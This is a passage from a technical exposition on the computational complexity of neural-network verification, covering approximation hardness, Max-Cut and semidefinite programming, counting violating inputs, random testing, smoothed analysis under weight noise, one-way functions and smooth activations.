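The running-time bounds so far apply to verifiers that must always be exactly right. An engineer might accept less, such as an estimate of a network's largest output that is at most 10% off, or evidence that fewer than one input in a thousand violates a property. Some of these weaker requests are much easier than verification, and others are no easier at all:

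- Estimating the largest output, or the smallest change to an input that changes its label, is NP-hard for general networks, however rough the estimate. For some families of networks, fast algorithms come within a fixed factor.
- Counting the violating inputs exactly is at least as hard as verification, and it is hard even for some networks that are easy to verify.
- Estimating the fraction of inputs that violate a property is easy, because random tests are enough.

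### Estimating the largest output

An algorithm approximates a positive maximum within a factor of 0.9 if it finds an input whose output is at least 90% of the maximum. This can be easy for the network g that the reduction builds from a 3-SAT formula. With 1,000 clauses and 50 variables, g is 975 at the midpoint of the box and never exceeds 1,000, so the midpoint achieves a factor of 0.975. But the value there doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable, which depends on whether the maximum is 1,000 or at most 999.

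Subtracting 999 from the output changes only one bias, but it makes approximating the maximum as hard as verification. The maximum is now 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if it is not. If an algorithm could always find an input whose output is within a factor of a million of a positive maximum, it would find a positive output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Froese and colleagues proved that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Having few inputs does not help much, because the problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. In their clique network with three colors, the maximum is either 6 or at most 5, so subtracting 5 from its output has the same effect as subtracting 999 from g.

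Allowing a fixed additive error does not make verification easier either. An answer with an error below ½ still distinguishes 1,000 from 999, and multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap from 1 to 1,000, so allowing a larger fixed error does not help. Similarly, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that finding the minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard for networks with one input and four units per layer.

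These arguments rely on shifting or scaling the output. An approximation factor is more meaningful if the output counts something, so that 0 has a fixed meaning. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives such a network for 3-SAT, with four ReLUs per clause. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the output is a third of the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding fractional inputs to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum is a third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, the maximum is 7/3.

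A random assignment makes a clause with three different variables false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that guaranteeing any larger fraction of the maximum is NP-hard. Soltanalian uses this result with a fraction of 9/10 to show that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose maximum output is m/3, where m is the number of clauses, from networks whose maximum is at most 90% of that. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the maximum for this family of networks than random guessing achieves on average.

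### The cut network

Better algorithms than random guessing exist for a network based on the maximum-cut problem. The problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible running between the groups. These edges form the cut. Soltanalian's network for this problem has one input per vertex, and its output is the sum over all edges {i, j} of

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)

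Each edge has its own copy of the two-ReLU network for |x₁ − x₂|, so the output is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and the vertices at 1.

Fractional inputs cannot give a larger output than the best corner of the box. If all inputs but one stay fixed, each distance is either constant or a V-shaped function of the remaining input. The sum of such functions is convex, so it is largest at 0 or 1. Starting from any point in the box, we can move each input in turn to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the larger output, and we reach a corner without ever lowering the output. The network therefore needs no gadgets to force its inputs to be binary, and its maximum on the box equals the size of the largest cut.

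For a triangle, the network has six ReLUs, and it outputs 2 at (1, 0, 0). No input gives a higher output, because the pairwise distances between any three numbers add up to twice the difference between the largest and the smallest. The largest cut also has two edges, since two of the three vertices must be in the same group.

Putting each vertex in a random group cuts half the edges on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a better algorithm in 1995:

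1. Give each vertex a vector of length 1 in place of a number. An edge scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the vectors of its two ends. The score is 0 if the vectors are equal and 1 if they are opposite.
2. Find the vectors with the highest total score. This is a semidefinite program, a generalization of a linear program that a computer can solve to any desired precision in polynomial time.
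3. Choose a random hyperplane through the origin, and group the vertices by the side on which their vectors lie.

The hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180. This probability is at least 0.878 times the edge's score at every angle. The ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845. The highest total score is never less than the size of the largest cut, because any cut corresponds to vectors that all point in one of two opposite directions. The algorithm therefore finds a cut with, on average, at least 0.878 times as many edges as the largest one.

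In the triangle, the best vectors are 120 degrees apart. Each edge scores 0.75, for a total of 2.25. The hyperplane separates each pair with probability ⅔, so the average cut has two edges, which is the maximum.

The total score also proves an upper bound on the network's output. Following ranges of values through the triangle's network proves only that the output is at most 6, because each of the six ReLUs can output up to 1. The semidefinite program proves that it is at most 2.25. For cut networks, the program is thus a sound but incomplete verifier, and it can fail to prove a true property of the form "the output is at most τ" only if the maximum output is more than 0.878τ.

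### The Unique Games Conjecture

For three decades after the algorithm appeared, nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a better factor. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) reports that the best earlier NP-hardness result covered only factors above 16/17, or about 0.941.

In 2007 Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor above Goemans and Williamson's is NP-hard (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*).

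The conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a coloring puzzle. Each vertex of a graph gets one of k colors, and each edge has a rule that pairs every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a color for one vertex determines the colors of all the vertices connected to it, and there are only k choices to try. This method fails if even the best coloring violates a few rules. The conjecture states that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some coloring obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles in which no coloring obeys more than 1%. It makes the same claim for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

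OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a version in Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz pointing out that OpenAI also proved the optimal hardness result for maximum cut directly, without using the conjecture. Beating 0.878 on cut networks is therefore NP-hard with no further assumption.

Verification can be NP-hard even when a network's maximum output is not close to the bound being checked. The theorem shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some cut contains at least 84% of the edges from graphs in which no cut contains more than 75%. Verifying that a cut network's output is at most 80% of the number of edges is therefore NP-hard even if its maximum output is guaranteed not to be between 75% and 84% of that number.

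This also explains why cut networks can have a good approximation algorithm even though general networks have none. If we subtract 80% of the number of edges from the output, the maximum is clearly positive for one group of graphs and negative for the other. An algorithm that could find an input achieving any fixed fraction of a positive maximum would then separate the two groups.

Sparse connections make approximation slightly easier. If no vertex has more than d edges, each input feeds at most 2d ReLUs. For this case, Buhai and colleagues improved the factor by about 1/d, ignoring logarithms, by shifting the dividing line for each vertex according to its neighbors' vectors. They also proved that for large d, no fast algorithm can improve the factor by much more, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

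In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the theorem of Khot and colleagues from cuts to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a given type as possible. For each of these problems, a semidefinite program followed by a suitable rounding step gives the best approximation factor that any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, again assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

### The smallest adversarial perturbation

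A user may want to know the shortest distance an input can move before its label changes, rather than the largest output. This distance is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Knowing it exactly would show, for every distance δ, whether the network is locally robust at that input.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, measured distance as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. They proved that approximating the smallest perturbation within a factor of 0.99 ln n is NP-hard, where n is the number of units. This factor grows slowly with n and is about 5.6 for n = 300.

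Two changes to the earlier "accept" and "reject" classifier rule out much larger factors, with distance measured as the largest coordinate difference:

1. Replace each input x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) before it enters g. This leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and moves all others to the nearer end of that range.
2. Add ReLU(x₁ − 1,000) to the score for "accept", using the original value of x₁.

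As before, the midpoint has the label "reject", and any satisfying assignment is ½ away and has the label "accept". If the formula is unsatisfiable, g stays at least ½ below the "reject" score, so the label changes only if the added term exceeds ½, which requires x₁ to be above 1,000.5. The smallest perturbation that changes the label is therefore at most ½ if the formula is satisfiable and more than 1,000 if it isn't. An estimate of this distance that is never too low and never more than 2,000 times too high would be enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The same argument works for larger factors if 1,000 is replaced with a larger number.

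A bound on how fast the output can change would also give a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that causes it. Suppose a classifier scores "7" higher than "1" by a margin M, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant L. Then no perturbation smaller than M/L can put "1" ahead. According to Froese and colleagues, computing L exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two.

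A fast program can still compute valid bounds on these quantities, as many practical verifiers do. But the results show that no fast program can compute bounds close to the true values for every network, unless P equals NP.

### Counting the violating inputs

Counting the inputs that violate a property would distinguish a network that violates it on a single input from one that violates it on half of all inputs. For networks with 0/1 inputs, this count is finite and equals 0 exactly when the property holds, so an exact count also answers the verification question.

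The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the short proofs of a yes-answer, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-hard. The checking network gives a direct proof, because its violating inputs are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula.

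Theorists believe #P-hard problems are much harder than NP-complete ones. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with instant answers to a #P-hard problem could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

Counting can be hard even if verification is trivial. Given a graph, we can build a network that outputs the sum of ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) over all edges {i, j}. With 0/1 inputs, each ReLU is the "and" gate from earlier, and the output is positive if both ends of some edge are 1. Since no weight is negative, a verifier can test the property "the output is 0" by running the network once with every input set to 1.

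The inputs that satisfy this property are the sets of vertices in which no two are joined by an edge. For a path of three vertices, these are the empty set, the three single vertices and the pair of end vertices, so five of the eight inputs satisfy the property and three violate it. Counting the satisfying sets in a general graph is #P-hard, so counting the violations is #P-hard too.

If the inputs are continuous, the counterpart of counting violations is computing the fraction of the input set's volume that violates the property. Computing this fraction exactly can be hard even for a purely affine network, which has no ReLUs and whose properties linear programming can verify in polynomial time. The violating inputs can be the part of a box on one side of a hyperplane, and Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of such a region is #P-hard.

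*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that even for networks of width 3, counting the valid encodings on which the output is 0 is #P-complete. Deciding whether these make up more than half of the valid encodings is complete for PP, the class of majority questions of this kind. It is not known whether similar results hold for all inputs from 0 to 1.

OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm counts satisfying assignments, so in theory it also speeds up exact counting for networks with short translations into 3-SAT. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

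Approximately counting the inputs that violate a property is still hard if the estimate must be within a given factor of the true count. For example, an estimate within a factor of two must be 0 if there are no violating inputs and positive if there is at least one, so computing it also determines whether any exist.

### Estimating the violating fraction

The problem becomes easy if the answer can be off by a fixed fraction of all inputs. A tester draws inputs at random from the allowed set, runs the network on each and records the share that violate the property. If the allowed set is a box, the tester only has to pick a random number for each coordinate to draw an input.

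Suppose that at least 0.1% of inputs violate the property. A random input then satisfies it with probability at most 0.999, and N independent random inputs all satisfy it with probability at most 0.999^N, which falls below 5% at N = 2,995. So if about 3,000 random tests find no violation, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the violating fraction is below 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the fraction were 0.1% or more, the tests would have found a violation at least 95% of the time.

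The number of tests depends on the fraction and the confidence level, but not on the number of inputs, layers or ReLUs. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes only 13,809 tests. Lowering the bound on the fraction to one in a million takes far more, about three million at 95% confidence. If the tests do find violations, 18,445 tests are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate the fraction to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

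Such a test has almost no chance of finding a very rare violation. For example, if a formula has 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, the property "the output is 0 for every assignment" is false for its checking network, but only one of the 2^100 possible inputs violates it. The chance that 3,000 random assignments include that input is about 2 × 10^−27. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 4 × 10^30 random assignments.

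The violation is even harder to find with continuous inputs. The output of the network g built from such a formula exceeds m − ½ only where the distances of the 100 inputs from their values in the satisfying assignment add up to less than ½. This region occupies less than 10^−188 of the box's volume.

Random tests can also miss violations that a fast algorithm would find. For example, a graph might have two groups of 50 vertices, with an edge between every two vertices from different groups. Its cut network has a maximum output of 2,500, because separating the two groups cuts every edge. A random corner of the box gives about 1,250, and the highest output among 3,000 random corners would probably be below 1,500, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 1,500. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm finds the full cut, because the best vectors for the two groups point in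 opposite directions.

A bound on the fraction of inputs that violate the property is useful if the network's inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the test inputs and rare failures are tolerable. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can use the network's weights to search for violations.

The table shows which requests escape the hardness, and at what cost.

| Request | Difficulty | What the user gives up |
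|---|---|---|
| Largest output within any fixed factor, general networks | NP-hard | – |
| Largest output within a factor above 0.878, cut networks | NP-hard | – |
| Largest output within a factor of 0.878, cut networks | Polynomial time | Verdicts when the maximum is close to the threshold |
| Smallest perturbation within any fixed factor | NP-hard | – |
| A valid bound with no promise of accuracy | Polynomial time | Any assurance that the bound will prove a true property |
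| Exact number of violating inputs | #P-hard | – |
| Violating fraction within a fixed error | Polynomial time, with random tests | Rare violations |

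## Does the hardness disappear on perturbed or random networks?

In every hard network so far, someone chose the weights to encode a formula or a graph. Training would almost never produce exactly those weights. If the hardness depends on them, a slight random change to each weight might make the networks easy to verify, and the worst case would matter little in practice.

The network of width 4 that packs an assignment into one number depends on exact weights. It multiplies any error by 4 each time it reads a digit, so an error of one in a million grows to about 1 after ten digits. Noise of one in a million would therefore garble any formula with many more than ten variables.

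### Why the simplex method is fast

This hope has a precedent in linear programming. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the region of solutions, using a pivot rule to choose a next corner that improves the objective. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program, but for almost every major pivot rule, theorists have found programs on which the method takes exponentially many steps.

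Victor Klee and George Minty published the first such family in 1972. With two variables, the task is to maximize x₂ subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4. The corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). Since x₂ increases along this list, a bad pivot rule can visit all four corners, although a single step leads from the first to the last. Extending the same construction to d variables gives a squashed cube with 2^d corners.

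Spielman and Teng (2008) explained the contrast in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* by measuring running time differently. An adversary chooses any instance, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to each number in it. The smoothed complexity of an algorithm is the largest expected running time the adversary can force. It is polynomial if it is bounded by a polynomial in the instance size and 1/σ. As σ approaches 0, this becomes worst-case analysis. If σ is very large, the noise outweighs the adversary's choice and the result is an average over random instances.

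Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. Their bound for d variables and n constraints was about σ^−30 · d^55 · n^86. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced the main term to σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · log(n)^(7/4) steps and showed that no simplex method can improve the exponent of σ. The usual interpretation is that slow instances stop being slow when perturbed slightly, so a user is unlikely to meet one.

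Bach, Black and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete (*Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, 2025). In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, but Gaussian noise makes all of them nonzero. If only the nonzero coefficients are perturbed, the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's programs under one standard pivot rule. Coefficients in practical programs can also depend on each other. In a well-known test problem, changing the coefficients of one constraint independently by just 0.1% makes the original solution violate it by 150% on average. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so independent noise may be a poor model of trained networks too.

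### Noise removes the effect of depth

Some of the complexity of deep networks is brittle in this way. A network that computes the repeated tent map has exponentially many linear pieces, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of them. They also proved that if the weights and biases are random, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of ReLUs, whatever the depth. In networks they trained to classify handwritten digits, the number of regions stayed within a small factor of its starting value throughout training.

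*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports a similar effect for networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. At random initialization, these networks have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the layer-by-layer limit from earlier allows about 148 million. A single hidden layer of 96 ReLUs can have at most 4,657 regions, so the random deep network has about as many as a shallow one of the same size can have.

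This does not make verification easy, because the reduction from 3-SAT needs only one hidden layer. The network it produces has exponentially many regions because it has many inputs.

### Long numbers and short numbers

Beier and Vöcking's *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization* works out when noise makes a large class of problems involving yes/no choices easier. One example is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, but a standard algorithm solves it in polynomial time when the values and weights have few digits.

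Noise makes the later bits of a long number irrelevant. Beier and Vöcking proved that, with high probability, the first few bits of each perturbed coefficient determine the best choice, and the number of bits needed is proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. An algorithm can therefore round the coefficients and solve the problem with the shorter numbers. But if a problem in this class is NP-hard even with short numbers, noise does not make it easy unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP without error in expected polynomial time.

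Their theorem does not cover neural networks, but it suggests what to expect from them. The network of width 4 needs weights with thousands of digits, while the 3-SAT network with one hidden layer needs only the weights −1, 0 and 1.

### A gap that outgrows the noise

The earlier 3-SAT network g is still not robust enough to prove that verification stays hard when its weights are perturbed. The guaranteed gap between its maximums for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas stays at 1 as the formula grows, but the number of weights increases, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to more than 1.

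Soltanalian instead uses the earlier network whose output is a third of the number of satisfied clauses. It has four ReLUs per clause. If l₁, l₂ and l₃ are the values of a clause's literals, three of the ReLUs compute ReLU(l₁ − ½), ReLU(l₂ − ½) and ReLU(l₃ − ½), each with output weight ⅔. The fourth computes ReLU((l₁ + l₂ + l₃)/3 − ⅓), with output weight −1. It cancels the excess if more than one literal is true:

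| True literals | First three ReLUs add | Fourth ReLU subtracts | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

Fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum, because moving a variable away from 0 or 1 lowers the output by a third of the distance for each literal that contains it. A failed clause adds back at most a third of the sum of the distances for its three literals, so the total gain never exceeds the total loss. With m clauses, the maximum is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

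Håstad's theorem again shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas, for which the network's maximum output is 20m/60, from formulas where u is at least m/10, for which it is at most 18m/60. Soltanalian asks the verifier whether the output is always at most 19m/60, so in both cases the maximum is at least m/60 away from the threshold, a margin that grows with the size of the formula.

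The noise model adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits, and clips it to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the threshold stay the same. Soltanalian sets the noise's standard deviation, σ, to 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

The proof bounds how far the noise can move the output at any input in the box:

1. Changing one weight or bias of a hidden ReLU by t changes that ReLU's output by at most t, because the inputs are between 0 and 1. The ReLU's own output weight is at most 2, so the network's output changes by at most 2t.
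2. Changing an output weight by t has a smaller effect, at most ⅔t, because no ReLU outputs more than ⅔ before the noise. Changing the output bias by t moves the output by t.
3. Adding up these factors over the whole network gives at most 23m.
4. The average size of each Gaussian change is about 0.8σ, so the total movement is at most about 0.8 × 23m × 2^−11 = 0.009m on average. The margin is m/60, or about 0.017m.

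Both quantities are proportional to m, so the margin stays larger at every size. Random variation around the average grows only as √m, so it matters less in larger formulas. Soltanalian proves that the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). This bound is about 0.03% for 64 clauses and less than 0.0004% for 100.

Soltanalian also tested the effect numerically with two formulas of eight clauses, one satisfiable and one not. At σ = 0.042, more than 80 times the level in the theorem, noise left the correct answer unchanged about 70% of the time for one copy of a formula and 99% of the time for 128 copies combined in one network. In a separate test, only one copy was unsatisfiable, so the gap did not grow with the network. The noise level that the proof's bound allowed fell from about 0.001 for one copy to less than 0.00001 for 128.

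### From a fast verifier to a fast algorithm for 3-SAT

Suppose that an exact verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ, whatever network the adversary chose before the noise. A randomized program could then separate Håstad's two kinds of formula:

1. Translate the formula into a network, copying the formula with new variables if necessary so that there are at least 64 clauses.
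2. Add noise to the network's weights and biases.
3. Run the verifier, but stop it after 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier finds that the property is false, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

The noise changes the answer with probability below 0.04%, and the verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%. Soltanalian allows another 1% for error because a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise. The program is therefore correct at least 97% of the time.

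BPP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time program can answer correctly with probability at least ⅔ on every input. If such a verifier existed, all of NP would be in BPP, because telling the two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. Every problem in BPP has polynomial-size circuits, so the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse by the Karp–Lipton theorem. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no such verifier exists, even for networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU has at most three inputs.

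The noise in this model affects only existing connections. If it also gave missing connections nonzero weights, the same calculation would work only if σ shrank in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of variables. This would still rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the network's size and 1/σ.

An engineer worried that hardware faults could alter a network's weights might ask whether a property holds for every choice of weights within a given range, rather than under random noise. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that finding a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks without activation functions, which linear programming can verify if their weights are fixed. The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights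 by unknown values.

Soltanalian's theorem shows that a little noise does not make every network easy to verify. But the adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, and the perturbed network stays close to one that encodes a formula. Training might never produce a network near one of these. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks, and that training could produce margins that make verification easier.

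### One-way functions

Cryptography relies on problems that are hard on typical instances, not just on ones chosen by an adversary. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert on average. Given only y = f(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to y. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, since multiplication is quick but recovering the primes seems much slower.

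A small circuit can compute f, so the gate-by-gate translation gives a small MLP that computes it too. For a typical y, the property "no 0/1 input gives the output y" is false, but finding a counterexample means inverting f. Even a verifier that reports only whether the property holds would let us invert f, because we could find the input one bit at a time, as we did earlier with satisfying assignments.

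The 3-SAT reduction needs a new network for each formula, whereas here the same network is used for all targets at a given input length and only the target output changes.

If we know that y came from f, the property "the network never outputs y" must be false, so checking it is trivial. A pseudorandom generator avoids this problem. It turns a short random string into a longer one that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from a truly random string. If the output is 20 bits longer than the input, at most about one in a million strings of the output's length can be produced. The property is then true for almost every random y and false for every y that the generator produced. Given an even mix of random and generated strings, a polynomial-time verifier could do barely better than guessing.

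### How shallow can these networks be?

Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2006), in *Cryptography in NC0*, showed that a function probably does not need many layers of mixing to be hard to invert. If any one-way function has circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length, there is also one in which each output bit depends on at most four input bits. The same holds for pseudorandom generators. Most standard cryptographic assumptions from number theory or algebra imply that such logarithmic-depth circuits exist.

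One hidden layer with at most eight ReLUs per output bit can compute any lookup table on four bits, and each ReLU has only four inputs.

The construction replaces f(x) with a randomized encoding, which reveals f(x) and nothing else about x. Suppose that f(x) is the exclusive or of four bits, which depends on all four. With three extra random bits r₁, r₂ and r₃, we can output these four bits instead, writing ⊕ for exclusive or:

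- x₁ ⊕ r₁
- r₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ r₂
- r₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ r₃
- r₃ ⊕ x₄

Each of the four outputs depends on at most three input bits, counting the random ones. Each random bit appears twice, so it cancels when we take the exclusive or of all four outputs, leaving x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄. Apart from that constraint, the outputs are random.

This example shows how to spread a computation over outputs that each depend on few bits, although its function is not one-way. Applebaum and colleagues do this for much more complicated functions. The encoded function is as hard to invert as the original, because a program that could invert it could also invert the original. Given y, the program would generate a random encoding of y, invert the encoded function on it to find x and the random bits, and keep x.

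*Minimizing Locality of One-Way Functions via Semi-Private Randomized Encodings* (Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, 2015) gave further evidence that three input bits per output bit are enough for a one-way function. Two are not enough, because each output bit then constrains only two variables, and inverting the function becomes a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

### What if a cipher is broken?

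Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that NP is not contained in BPP, which is the assumption behind Soltanalian's theorem, and therefore that P ≠ NP. The converse is not known to hold. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* calls basing one-way functions on P ≠ NP a long-standing open question.

The obvious way to show that typical instances are hard is to prove that a program that solves them could be used to solve every instance. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) cites a result by Bogdanov and Trevisan that makes one form of this reduction unlikely. If all the queries had to be fixed before any were answered, such a reduction would put NP inside a version of coNP with advice strings. It therefore remains possible that verification is hard in the worst case but that no one-way functions exist.

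Particular cryptographic candidates can fail without settling whether the hardness disappears on perturbed or random networks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

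If someone finds a fast way to invert a function, the network that computes it is no longer an example of average-case hardness, but other candidates may still be one-way. Applebaum and colleagues point out that the existence of their shallow one-way functions follows from a variety of assumptions, so a weakness in one algebraic structure would not rule them out. Leonid Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any one-way function exists.

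## What changes with other activations, finite precision or richer properties?

The results so far apply to ReLU networks that run once, compute with exact numbers and have to satisfy linear inequalities. Many real networks differ from this. Rounding numbers to a fixed format changes the complexity very little. Other changes make verification harder, and for some questions no algorithm exists.

### Smooth activation functions

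Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and tanh rises similarly from −1 to 1. For a ReLU network, a verifier can fix an activation pattern and solve a linear program, but this doesn't work for sigmoid or tanh networks because those functions have no linear pieces.

Even comparing two outputs for a single known input can be a problem. The outputs are usually irrational, so a computer can only approximate them, though to any number of digits. If they differ, computing enough digits will show which is larger, but if they are equal, the computer might never be able to confirm it. Wurm points out that a program may therefore be unable to determine which output is the largest, and so which label the network gives.

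*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) linked this difficulty to an open problem from the 1950s. Alfred Tarski had found an algorithm that decides any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". He asked whether an algorithm still exists if the statements can also contain the exponential function e^x. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that one does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes a positive answer as a conjecture.

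An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid networks, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (e^x + 1)y = e^x. A similar equation describes tanh.

Isac and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a verifier can handle networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(t) = ln(1 + ReLU(t)). Such a verifier would solve Tarski's problem, because these functions can be combined into a logarithm. If x is at least 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is ln x. If x is between 0 and 1,

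σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. At x = ½, for example, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, or ln ½. The network computes σ rather than its inverse, but the property can require that some input a satisfies σ(a) = x, which forces a to be σ⁻¹(x).

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since for positive numbers c = ab exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. An affine map can only multiply an unknown by a fixed weight, but with logarithms the verifier's question can contain products of unknowns. It can also contain exponentials, because y = e^x exactly when x = ln y.

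A verifier only decides whether there is an input of a certain kind, while Tarski's statements can mix "for every" and "there is". Isac and colleagues get around this difference with another result by Macintyre and Wilkie, about the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). An algorithm can rewrite any statement about this function so that it only uses "there is", and a method for deciding the rewritten statements would solve Tarski's original problem.

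The converse depends on NLReLU. Verification might be decidable for networks with only sigmoid or tanh units, even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that it is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

Squaring also lets a network multiply unknowns, since ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. Reachability for networks of squaring units is therefore as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problems that reduce to this question form the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and is probably larger. Tarski's algorithm solves every problem in ∃ℝ, so verification is at least decidable for these networks.

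### Allowing a tolerance

Verification with smooth activations is back in NP if the verifier only has to be right when the answer is clear. Bournez and colleagues define such a problem using a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the target set, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. For cases in between, either answer is acceptable.

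Suppose δ = 0.04. The short proof of a yes-answer is an input with a limited number of digits. A computer runs the network on this input with enough precision to keep the total error below 0.01, and accepts if the calculated output is within 0.06 of the target. If the correct answer is "yes", some input gives a calculated distance of at most 0.05, and if it is "no", every input gives one of more than 0.07. Rounding errors can grow from layer to layer, but a polynomial number of digits is enough to keep the total error below 0.01.

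The problem is still NP-hard with other activations such as softplus, ln(1 + e^t), which is a smooth version of ReLU. The scaled function ln(1 + e^(kt))/k differs from ReLU(t) by at most 0.7/k. Let g be the network with one hidden layer from the 3-SAT reduction, and let N be its number of ReLUs. Replacing every ReLU in g with the scaled function, using k = 10N, changes the output by at most 0.07. The maximum of g is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 otherwise, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.1 could still tell the two cases apart.

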